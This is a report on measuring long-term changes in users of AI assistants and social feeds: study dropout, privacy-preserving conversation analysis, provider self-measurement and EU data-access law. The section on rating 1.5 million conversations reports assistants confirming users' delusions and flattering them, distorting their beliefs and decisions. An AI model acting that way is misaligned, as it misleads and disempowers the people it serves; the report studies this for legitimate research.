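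(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 ≈ 13.5%

That is about 36 of the 263 people. Nobody knows which 36, so researchers compare the groups twice, once without the 36 loneliest people and once without the 36 least lonely. Apart from random error, the effect on people who would have finished in either group must lie between the two results.

If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.5% of people from one end moves the average by about 0.25 SD. Adjusting for a baseline score that correlates at 0.7 with the final score reduces this shift to about 0.18 SD. If the reported reduction of 0.10 SD is the difference at the end, the bounds run from a reduction of 0.28 SD to an increase of 0.08 SD. They include zero, so dropout alone could in principle account for the finding. The follow-up two weeks later has the same weakness, since 76% of the two-week group answered it, compared with 66% of the control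 group.

These are worst cases, and the extra finishers are unlikely to be exactly the least lonely people in the group. Zhao and colleagues used less pessimistic methods. Their main model includes the answers people gave before they left, and assumes that people who dropped out resemble those who stayed after adjusting for the recorded information. They also weighted the finishers to represent people who were likely to drop out, and got similar estimates. Both methods fail if people left for unrecorded reasons related to loneliness, such as a sudden improvement in their social lives. Lee bounds allow for that, but their own assumption is doubtful here, since some people may have left because they couldn't manage two weeks without AI but would have managed one day.

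Dropout was much less of a threat in the X experiment. It was 22.7% among people who had to change feeds and 20.9% among those who didn't (p = 0.077). Equalizing completion rates would require trimming only about 2.3% of the finishers who kept their feed, which moves the average by about 0.055 SD. This gives rough bounds of 0.07 to 0.18 SD for the 0.12 SD shift among people who started using the algorithm, though the dropout figures combine people who started on either feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated Lee bounds from the full data and concluded that dropout doesn't explain their results.

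Both dropout rates are higher than the 17.8% implied by the counts of 6,043 people after the first survey and 4,965 after the last, probably because the researchers assigned feeds during the first survey and the rates include people who abandoned it after being assigned one. Other outcomes had far more missing data. The researchers obtained lists of followed accounts for 2,387 people and recordings of feeds at the end for 599, so low dropout from the survey does little to show whether those smaller groups are representative.

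### A panel that lost most of its members

Zhang and colleagues lost 62.9% of their Character.AI panel in a year, mostly because about 59.5% of the original members were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and the researchers had no other way to contact them. Of the roughly 478 people they could still reach, 439 answered, or about nine in ten.

Even so, people with higher wellbeing at the start were less likely to return, as were heavier chatbot users. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for a one-SD increase in use. This makes simple comparisons between the two surveys misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 on a seven-point scale among the original 1,182 people and 4.41 among the 439 who returned. Some of that drop may be real, but some of it arises because people who were more satisfied were more likely to leave the panel. This bias is in the opposite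 direction from the one in the wellbeing example above.

To correct for dropout, the researchers used a two-step method developed by the economist James Heckman. They first used each person's answers in the first survey and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific to estimate their chance of returning. They then added a term to their main models that is larger for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. If unmeasured reasons for returning also affect people's chatbot use or wellbeing, this term can adjust for that effect.

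The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with the outcome. The number of completed Prolific tasks seems to meet this condition. It was the strongest predictor of returning, and people who had completed more tasks were more likely to return. But people who do many online tasks may also spend more time alone at a computer, which could affect both their wellbeing and their chatbot use. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured reasons for returning and the unmeasured reasons for later chatbot engagement was 0.29 to 0.37, which suggests that people who returned were more engaged than those who didn't. The researchers accept that no correction can fully recover what the missing people would have said.

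Another 108 people returned to the survey but had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues recorded their use, companionship and self-disclosure as zero and kept them in the main analysis. Dropping them would have caused survivorship bias. Zero is correct for use but questionable for self-disclosure, which the survey measured by asking people, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they found it easier to open up to a chatbot. Someone who has stopped using an app may still think it was easy to confide in, and a zero puts them below the lowest possible answer. Coding a quarter of the sample this way could have affected the results, but the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the analysis on the 331 people who were still using chatbots.

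### Losing track of who is who

Website experiments can lose track of people who still use the site, because many sites recognise visitors by their browser cookies. Microsoft's experimentation team warns that someone who clears their cookies can end up in the other group on their next visit, and advises using cookies to assign people only in short experiments.

Suppose a test has two equal groups, 10% of users clear their cookies each month, and the site randomly reassigns them to a group when they do. After six months, about 47% of users will have cleared their cookies at least once. If the effect builds up evenly with exposure and doesn't fade, the measured effect will be about 78% of the true effect at six months and about 60% at a year, because each group increasingly contains people who have spent months using the other version.

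Keeping only people with old cookies doesn't solve this. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* points out that people who keep their cookies become less representative as a test goes on. They may be less concerned about privacy, for example, or less skilled with technology. Signed-in accounts are more stable, and most regular users of an assistant have one, but people can still open a second account or ask questions without signing in.

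Dmitriev and colleagues' paper on the pitfalls of long experiments covers lost cookies, survivorship and what they call perceived trends. A perceived trend can appear by chance when researchers plot a running average that they update each week. If the estimates from the first weeks happen to be too low, later weeks will pull the average up, and the effect will seem to grow. Independent estimates for each month avoid that particular mistake. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that these pitfalls may affect the results of a long experiment more than any true difference between the groups does, and that their remedies only partly solve the problem.

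Records can also go missing for people who stay in the study. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev and colleagues describe an app whose push notifications woke phones for long enough to send stored usage records over wifi. The company received more records from the phones, but the counts on its own servers didn't change. A study of drift could mistake this increase for growing use. The researchers recommend measuring how many records go missing, either by comparing the phone's records with the server's or by numbering records on the phone and looking for gaps.

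### What a study has to disclose

Readers can judge most of these problems only if researchers publish the right numbers. A report on a long study should include:

- How many people the researchers assigned to each group, and how many remained in each at every survey. Separate counts are necessary for outcomes that only some participants provided, such as browsing records.
- The smallest effect the study planned to detect and the standard error it achieved, with the assumed correlation between surveys. If the researchers expected drift to accumulate or fade, they should say how fast.
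- How many people complied, how the researchers checked, and the difference in actual use between the groups.
- What people were like when they dropped out, including their last recorded answers, and why they left if anyone asked them.
- Whether people who stopped using the product stayed in the analysis, and what values the researchers gave them.
- The main result under more than one assumption about the missing people, including Lee bounds when dropout differs between groups.
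- For experiments on a platform, how the system identified users and what share of identifiers disappeared each month.
- Every outcome the researchers tested, and any change from the preregistered plan. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare only the first and last surveys, and switched to a model that uses all of them. They disclosed the change and reported that an analysis of the final survey gave similar estimates.

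## Aggregate analysis of conversations under privacy limits

A company that runs an assistant doesn't have to recruit participants, because it already stores its users' conversations. But people tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and few would want the company's staff to read these conversations. Some providers therefore have language models read them and show analysts only labels, totals and summaries. Analysts can then study millions of conversations, but the privacy rules also remove information needed to measure drift.

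### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), since renamed Anthropic Insights. A language model reads each conversation and records a few features, such as the topic and what the user asked for. Software counts simpler ones, such as the number of turns. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm groups them into clusters. A third model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. Finally, the system sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories, such as writing, to narrow ones, such as help with a dark comedy.

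Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Anthropic instructs the model that describes each conversation to leave out private details. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person with a hundred similar chats can't form a cluster alone. Anthropic also instructs the model that summarizes the clusters to omit private details. Another model then deletes any cluster whose summary still contains them. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

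"Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use" reports an audit of 5,000 conversations that found no private information in Clio's final clusters. In a separate test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right broad category. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but dependence on an assistant is harder to recognise than a topic. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could easily afford one every week.

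### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions, so the exact guarantee is hard to state, as *Urania* (2025) points out. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on their own copy of Clio that an outsider who added conversations to the data could recover the medical history in up to 65% of a set of artificial medical chats. They didn't attack the live system. Anthropic has reported that outside auditors couldn't identify any of its users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider strong enough attackers.

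Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. An analysis has this property if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether a particular record was in the data. Analysts achieve this by adding random noise. If one record can change a count by at most 1, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε is enough.

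*Urania* applies this guarantee to chatbot conversations from start to finish. It clusters them with a differentially private method, has a model extract keywords, and releases only noisy counts of those keywords. The noise hides a name that appears in only one conversation, even if the model fails to remove it. The results are less detailed than Clio's written descriptions, which Tamkin and colleagues say make such formal guarantees difficult to apply.

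If differential privacy treats each conversation as a separate record, someone with 200 conversations about their divorce gets much weaker protection than someone with one. It also doesn't hide facts about groups. If the results show that people who ask about a certain drug usually have a certain illness, anyone who knows that a friend asks about the drug can guess that the friend has the illness. Neither method limits what the company can see, since it holds the original conversations.

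Studies of drift have a further problem because they publish the same figures repeatedly, and each release weakens the privacy guarantee. Suppose a company wants a total ε of 1 for each person over a year of weekly reports. By the simplest accounting, each report gets about 0.02, and the noise on a single count has a standard deviation of about 74 people. That hardly matters for a topic with 15,000 users, but it would hide most changes in a group of 100 heavily dependent users. Clio's minimum cluster sizes can also hide small groups.

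### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to look for the situational disempowerment described earlier. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and rated each for three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion potential, for example when the assistant confirms a user's delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential, when users hand moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
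- Action distortion potential, when users let the assistant make or carry out decisions that depend on their values, such as what to write in a breakup message.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no apparent risk, which left 110,233, or 7.35%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the risk in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might increase that risk: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

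| Finding | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe value judgement or action distortion potential | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that went against their values | 0.018% |

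The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% for health and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Reality distortion came mostly from the assistant agreeing with users rather than inventing facts, and it usually got worse as the conversation went on.

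Sharma and colleagues compared Opus 4.5's ratings with those of one person, who gave 50 English conversations seven ratings each. They report that the model matched the person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is generous, because one level can separate a mild rating, which most of the analysis ignores, from a moderate one. In a separate test, the screening model removed about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe on at least one measure.

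Fifty conversations are too few to check ratings of rare events. If a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So even if Opus 4.5 wrongly rated none of the 50 as severe for reality distortion, its false alarm rate could still be 6%. At that rate, false alarms among the conversations that passed the screen would make up 0.44% of the whole sample, nearly six times the 0.076% that the researchers found. The test therefore can't rule out that many of the severe cases were false alarms. The researchers warn against reading their figures as precise, and the large differences between topics are more convincing than any single percentage.

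Claude's users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and on average about 80% of ratings are thumbs up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. It was also higher when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, since people who believe what the assistant told them have no reason to complain. Conversations with signs of a regretted action scored well below average. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer.

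These ratings matter because companies train assistants partly on what people prefer. Anthropic uses preference models to score answers during training, and the researchers tested one of them on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change how common distorting answers were. This suggests that such training neither strongly encourages distortion nor corrects it.

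### Whether risky conversations became more common

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in conversations with a thumbs rating, which it keeps longer. They analysed 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Moderate vulnerability rose the most, to about 4%.

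The increase came at about the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued over several months, so the releases alone probably can't explain it. The six riskiest topics also took up a growing share of conversations. The rate rose within those topics too, so the change in topics doesn't explain the whole trend.

The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to disclose problems. As models improve, fewer people will complain about obvious mistakes, and personal conversations will make up more of the remaining feedback. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which fits this explanation, though users may have liked the newer models more.

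The researchers also found that months in which mental health was a more popular topic tended to have more risky conversations about it (a correlation of 0.92). But any two figures that rise over the same 14 months usually correlate strongly, so this adds little. The trend is reasonable evidence that the conversations people rated had changed, but much weaker evidence that individual users had, because the researchers didn't follow the same people from month to month.

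### Following the same users at OpenAI

Clio keeps descriptions of what people said but doesn't follow individuals. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI researchers kept labels for each conversation instead of its text, and linked those labels to users' accounts.

The labels came from 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question, such as whether the assistant used a pet name. Five broad classifiers check for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 check for specific behaviour, such as seeking support, and run only if a related broad classifier has found such signs.

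The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, meaning anyone who had been among its top 1,000 users on any day. Even among the heavy users, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Emotional use was concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a few people triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could easily miss a large change in such a small group.

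To measure change over time, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of each heavy user's conversations that triggered a classifier. Among people with at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or sloped down, and a small number sloped up. People entered the study on an unusually busy day, which could by itself produce some of the downward slopes. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the upward slopes came from ChatGPT or from events in people's lives.

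The linked survey gives the classifiers some support. Respondents who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered them more often, but only about 400 respondents had mostly English conversations. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, while the survey appeared only on the website, so the survey probably missed many of the people the study was about.

Logs can also make a feature look more influential than it is. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers for emotional content flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. But the 28-day trial with MIT, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. The difference in the logs is probably because people who want emotional conversations choose voice.

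### When the mix of conversations changes

The share of risky conversations can rise even if no kind of conversation becomes riskier. Suppose a classifier flags 3% of personal conversations and 0.5% of all others. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 20% of the total, the overall flagged rate rises by a third.

| | Personal share | Personal rate | Other rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
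| January | 10% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| December, if only the mix changes | 20% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.00% |
| December, if personal conversations also become riskier | 20% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 1.12% |

A changing mix of conversations can also hide a real increase. Suppose personal conversations fall from 20% to 10% of the total because more people use the assistant for coding. If the rate in personal conversations rises from 3% to 5% and the rate in all others stays at 0.5%, the overall rate falls from 1.00% to 0.95%.

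The mix of conversation topics can change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app in one recent week touched on politics or social issues, and the company expected that share to grow as the election approached. A measure of political influence that mostly detects political conversations would therefore rise in November even if Claude had no more influence on anyone than before.

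### Keeping a series comparable

Fixed topic weights remove the effect of a changing topic mix. In the last row of the table, applying January's 10% personal share to December's rates gives 0.81%, so only 0.06 points of the 0.37-point rise remain. But people bringing more of their personal lives to an assistant may itself be drift. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more likely to choose an AI for personal issues. Providers should therefore publish both the personal share and the rate at fixed weights.

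The weights also need categories that stay the same. Clio forms new clusters from each sample, so a cluster from January may have no exact match in July. Even with fixed categories, "personal" conversations could change from being mostly about gift ideas to being mostly about divorce, and the weights wouldn't correct for that.

A frozen classifier, meaning the same model with the same instructions, prevents changes in the classifier from looking like changes in users. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are risky, and a classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. It will report a rate of 0.60%. If a new version wrongly flags 0.4%, the reported rate will rise to 0.80% even if users haven't changed. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by rating every month's conversations with the same models and instructions. Over several years, a provider may have to retire the model or delete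 the old conversations. It could keep a fixed set of conversations whose users had consented, and run the old and new classifiers on them to measure the difference.

Even a frozen classifier's results can depend on conversation length. In the 28-day trial, OpenAI's researchers marked a conversation if any message in it triggered a classifier, and they note that this can produce more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 18% of those with twenty. If conversations grew longer over time, they would then appear to be getting more emotional.

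Grouping users by tenure, meaning how long they have used the assistant, helps when the population is growing. Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude for work are based on about a million conversations from a seven-day period, with follow-ups planned every six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Each report describes whoever used Claude that week. Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of conversations in people's first months and 1.0% after a year. If a million new users join a million long-standing ones, and both groups use the assistant equally, the overall rate will fall from 1.0% to 0.75%, even though each person's rate rises with use.

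Comparing newer and longer-term users in the same week avoids this, because both groups will have seen the same news and usually the same model. Anthropic says that Clio never analyses any specific individual's behaviour, which rules out following one person for a year. But Clio could probably record account age and still report only on large groups. The comparison would still be imperfect, because early adopters differ from later ones and people who quit are missing.

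Surveys linked to usage data can show what happens outside the conversation. Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, describes the most recent provider study of this kind, by Anthropic. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, reached 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage data. The study found no clear relationship between how much people used Claude and their wellbeing. People who used it more deliberately reported higher wellbeing, but they may have felt better to begin with.

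Among those who answered both surveys, confidence in their own abilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among 18- to 24-year-olds. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in use explained the fall. Without a group of non-users, the study can't show whether young people in general became less confident over those six months. It also lost 72% of its participants, and the volunteers were paid, so the remaining sample may not represent Claude's users.

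### What a single transcript can't show

Without linked surveys, researchers have only the conversations themselves, and Sharma and colleagues analyzed each one separately. Suppose a user asks whether to send an angry message to her sister, the assistant says yes, and she replies "perfect". The transcript doesn't show whether she sent it, what she would have done without the assistant, or whether she used to make such decisions alone. If she regrets it a week later, she may never tell the assistant, so Sharma and colleagues regard their counts of actual harm as a lower bound.

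The ratings also depend on how people divide their conversations. Someone who asks for 200 decisions in one long thread may get a severe rating for action distortion because the pattern is visible, while the same requests spread over 200 chats may get 200 mild ratings. If a redesigned app encouraged people to start new chats more often, severe cases would seem to disappear.

Linking only the labels from a person's conversations, as OpenAI did, would reveal patterns across them without storing any text. But even a complete set of conversations doesn't show what the person says, or stops saying, to friends. For example, a classifier can detect that people ask the assistant for advice more often, but not whether they ask anyone else less often.

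### When providers measure themselves

The companies that hold these conversations also have a financial interest in the results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from publishing usage data. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that labs' analyses often answer the labs' own questions. In the paper's pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, but Anthropic collected the data.

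Sharma and colleagues' paper, which lists Anthropic as the affiliation of two of its four authors, shows that a company will sometimes publish unflattering findings. But outsiders can't see which analyses a company chose not to publish. The same problem affects choices that look technical, such as where to set a classifier's threshold between mild and moderate. Claude models also rated conversations with other Claude models, and a model that tends to flatter users may be bad at recognising flattery.

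A company could reduce these problems by announcing the classifier, the topic weights and the publication dates before it sees any results. It could also give outsiders the right to publish what they find. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, can now assess Anthropic's risks and safety practices from inside the company and publish their findings without its approval, subject to limited redactions. A similar arrangement for research on users would let outsiders check analyses the company hadn't published.

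Outsiders can already check some of the methods, because OpenAI and Sharma et al. have published the instructions they gave their classifiers. Researchers can use these instructions to rate conversations from public datasets or from users who donate them, and compare the results with ratings from several people instead of one.

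## How independent researchers obtain the data

Anyone can try out a company's published classifier on donated conversations, but this doesn't show how the company's own users have changed. To find that out, outside researchers need records that the provider holds. A study of drift needs:

- Everything the system showed each person, with dates and positions, as well as what the person clicked. For an assistant, this means its answers and whatever it had stored about the user at the time.
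- Assignment records, which list the version of the product each person received, when they received it and how likely they were to get it.
- A stable pseudonymous identifier, which is a code that replaces a person's name and stays the same for as long as they have the account.
- The dates on which the company changed its model, its ranking or its instructions to the assistant.
- The same records for people who stopped using the product, up to the day they left.

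Leaving out one of these can ruin a study. If a company replaces its codes every three months to protect privacy, two years of logs become eight separate three-month panels, each too short to follow a change that takes a year. If it deletes the records of people who close their accounts, the remaining data will have survivorship bias.

For years, researchers got platform data only when a company chose to share it, and companies have been sharing less. In 2023, Twitter, now X, ended academics' free access to its API, the channel through which software requests data (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool.

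### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest services to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being. It applies to services that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to the data.

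Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only the data they need for the research. They can work for a nonprofit or a university.

Companies have often resisted giving researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for research ahead of Hungary's elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. They have to act quickly,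 though, and the same group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long. The Commission considers it unlawful for a platform to delay access by more than two months, according to *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises of free access and faster vetting. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) notes that X had not granted direct access to any researcher in one public tracker of applications.

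Public data includes what people post, but not what their feeds showed them. A researcher could use it to study how people's language changes, as the study of AI companion users' social media posts did, but couldn't link the change to what they had seen. Most drift studies would therefore need access under paragraph 4, which covers data that companies don't make public.

Only "vetted researchers" can use paragraph 4. As well as meeting the conditions above, they must belong to a research organisation, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. Many drift studies would fit, such as those on whether a feed changes political beliefs (a risk to civic discourse) or whether a chatbot makes people lonelier (a risk to mental well-being). A study of whether a music app narrows people's tastes probably wouldn't qualify.

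A delegated act, secondary law that fills in the details, followed in July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what vetted researchers can request, including individual histories of what people saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Companies should also supply documentation such as changelogs, which could provide version dates. This covers most of what a drift study needs. But "results" could mean a table of averages, so researchers should also ask which test group each person was assigned to. The examples don't mention people who have left the service, so researchers should ask for their records too.

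Each EU member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator that handles applications for data. Since late October 2025, researchers have applied through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in the company's country always makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

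The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with the deadline and the conditions of access. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or sharing them would create serious vulnerabilities. If the regulator refuses to make the changes, the company can propose mediation, which could take up to 65 more working days. Together, the decision and mediation could take 145 working days, or nearly seven months, not counting extensions or the time spent on the company's objections.

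### Applications so far

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. Most were for social media data on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access.

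That was still true in mid-September, when Katrin Weller of GESIS, the institute that runs the German browsing panel, told a conference that regulators had approved none of the applications (summarised in Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine 2026) says that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI search summaries. This conflicts with Weller's account, and AlgorithmWatch may have applied for access but not yet received it. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, a French report on a Commission official's talk in November, describes the procedure but mentions no approvals. Probably few researchers, if any, had obtained non-public data a year after the portal opened.

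*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes their team's rejected data request. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API didn't reliably provide, and for non-public data such as the posts users had reported and the internal guidelines for moderators.

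They applied on the day the portal opened and received a rejection about 80 working days later. The application failed on five of seven counts:

- The team hadn't proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers.
- It hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests.
- It hadn't shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- It hadn't justified the data and the time frames.
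- It hadn't explained what it would publish and how it would protect personal data.

The team failed on the first count because its documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator, which made the decision. The Dutch regulator had also assessed the application, but its opinion wasn't binding. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They recommend treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

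Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the Article 40 procedure, so even well-informed researchers can fail. But they applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance, so their case is weak evidence of how the regulator will treat better-prepared applications. Researchers studying drift will probably find it hardest to justify the data and time frames they request, because they may need several years of individual histories, whereas the TikTok request concerned one election.

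### Which AI assistants the law covers

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot the European Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine because it can search the web. The Commission announced the decision on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations. ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

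The Commission last changed its list of designated services in August, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal summary updated in October. Claude and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI were not on the list, so Article 40 did not cover them. AI features inside a designated service, such as the summaries in Google's search results, should fall under the rules for that service.

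It is unclear whether researchers will be able to request data on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people use ChatGPT through its chat function, which doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, so it could treat ChatGPT's search and chat functions differently. But companies have to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting chat as one. The Commission can also investigate the systems behind ChatGPT "where applicable", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

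If researchers could request only ChatGPT's search data, they might be able to study how ChatGPT affects political beliefs, but not whether it replaces friends, because someone who talks to it every evening about a breakup may never trigger a web search.

The law may also change. The Commission began evaluating the DSA in December 2026, including the range of services it covers, and should finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

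### Existing data and new experiments

The delegated act gives researchers access to "data held by" providers, and a provider can ask the regulator to change a request for data that don't exist. This suggests that researchers can't use Article 40 to make a provider run an experiment, create a holdout group or survey its users.

Independent researchers can ask a company for the records of experiments it has already run. Facebook, for instance, has withheld ads from some users since 2013. A vetted researcher could request the assignments and exposure histories from a holdout like this and analyse outcomes that the company never published. But the records would show what people saw and did, not what they believed. To learn that, the researcher would have to survey the same people, and a right to data doesn't include a right to contact users.

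Researchers also have to work out which data exist. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller describes the existing catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers can request data that a catalogue doesn't list, though they may have to guess what to ask for.

Companies also delete data. If a provider keeps conversations for only three months, every conversation from before the application will be gone by the time a seven-month procedure ends. Researchers can't study those conversations unless the company kept them for another purpose or stored labels from them.

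### Routes outside the law

In a joint study, a company can change its product for a random group of users and survey them, which Article 40 probably can't require it to do. Meta did this with Guess and colleagues during the 2020 election, and OpenAI worked with MIT on the 28-day ChatGPT trial. The main criticism is that the researchers depend on the company. Michael Wagner, the Meta project's outside observer, concluded in 2023 that the research was independent, but only by Meta's permission, and that it shouldn't be a model for later projects.

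Even if researchers conduct every joint study honestly, the published results may be misleading. Suppose ten teams propose studies of drift, and the company accepts only the four in which it expects to find little. All four may be accurate, but readers will underestimate how much drift the product causes. Preregistration and a guaranteed right to publish protect the studies that take place, but they don't help with the proposals a company turns down.

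Provider-run programmes have the same problem, and the company can end them at any time, as Meta did with CrowdTangle. Outside groups also have to trust the company's data, as they did in Anthropic's pilot.

Browser extensions and donated histories need permission only from participants, so Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's help to study its algorithm.

| Route | Shows what people saw | Can vary the product at random | Main weakness |
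|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40, paragraph 4 | Yes, if the company kept the records | No, but can cover the company's past tests | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |
| Joint study | Yes | Yes | The company chooses which studies go ahead |
| Provider-run programme | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | The company can end it |
| Browser extension | Yes, on desktop computers | Yes, for feeds on desktop computers | Misses phone apps |
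| Donated history | Partly | No | Files are often incomplete |

Laws elsewhere may help researchers less. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand data from platforms, and the High Court rejected a challenge by TikTok, X and Meta to its requests. According to LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, the companies must hand over figures on user activity by age group and on people's exposure to content that moderators later acted on. Ofcom will use the figures for its own regulatory work, so the ruling doesn't give researchers access. Boutopoulou, who works for a taskforce on access to platform data, argues that Britain needs to give researchers better access so they can check whether new protections for teenagers work.

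### Privacy and trade secrets

While the EU was drafting the rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller replies that the same platforms regularly sell such data. X's case supports her. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that anyone who paid X at least $5,000 a month could get the same public data it offered researchers.

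This reply works for public posts but not for private conversations, which companies don't normally sell. Removing names isn't enough to protect people, because two years of someone's chats may mention their town, job and illness, which could identify them. Drift studies need long histories, so they carry a greater privacy risk than a study of a single week.

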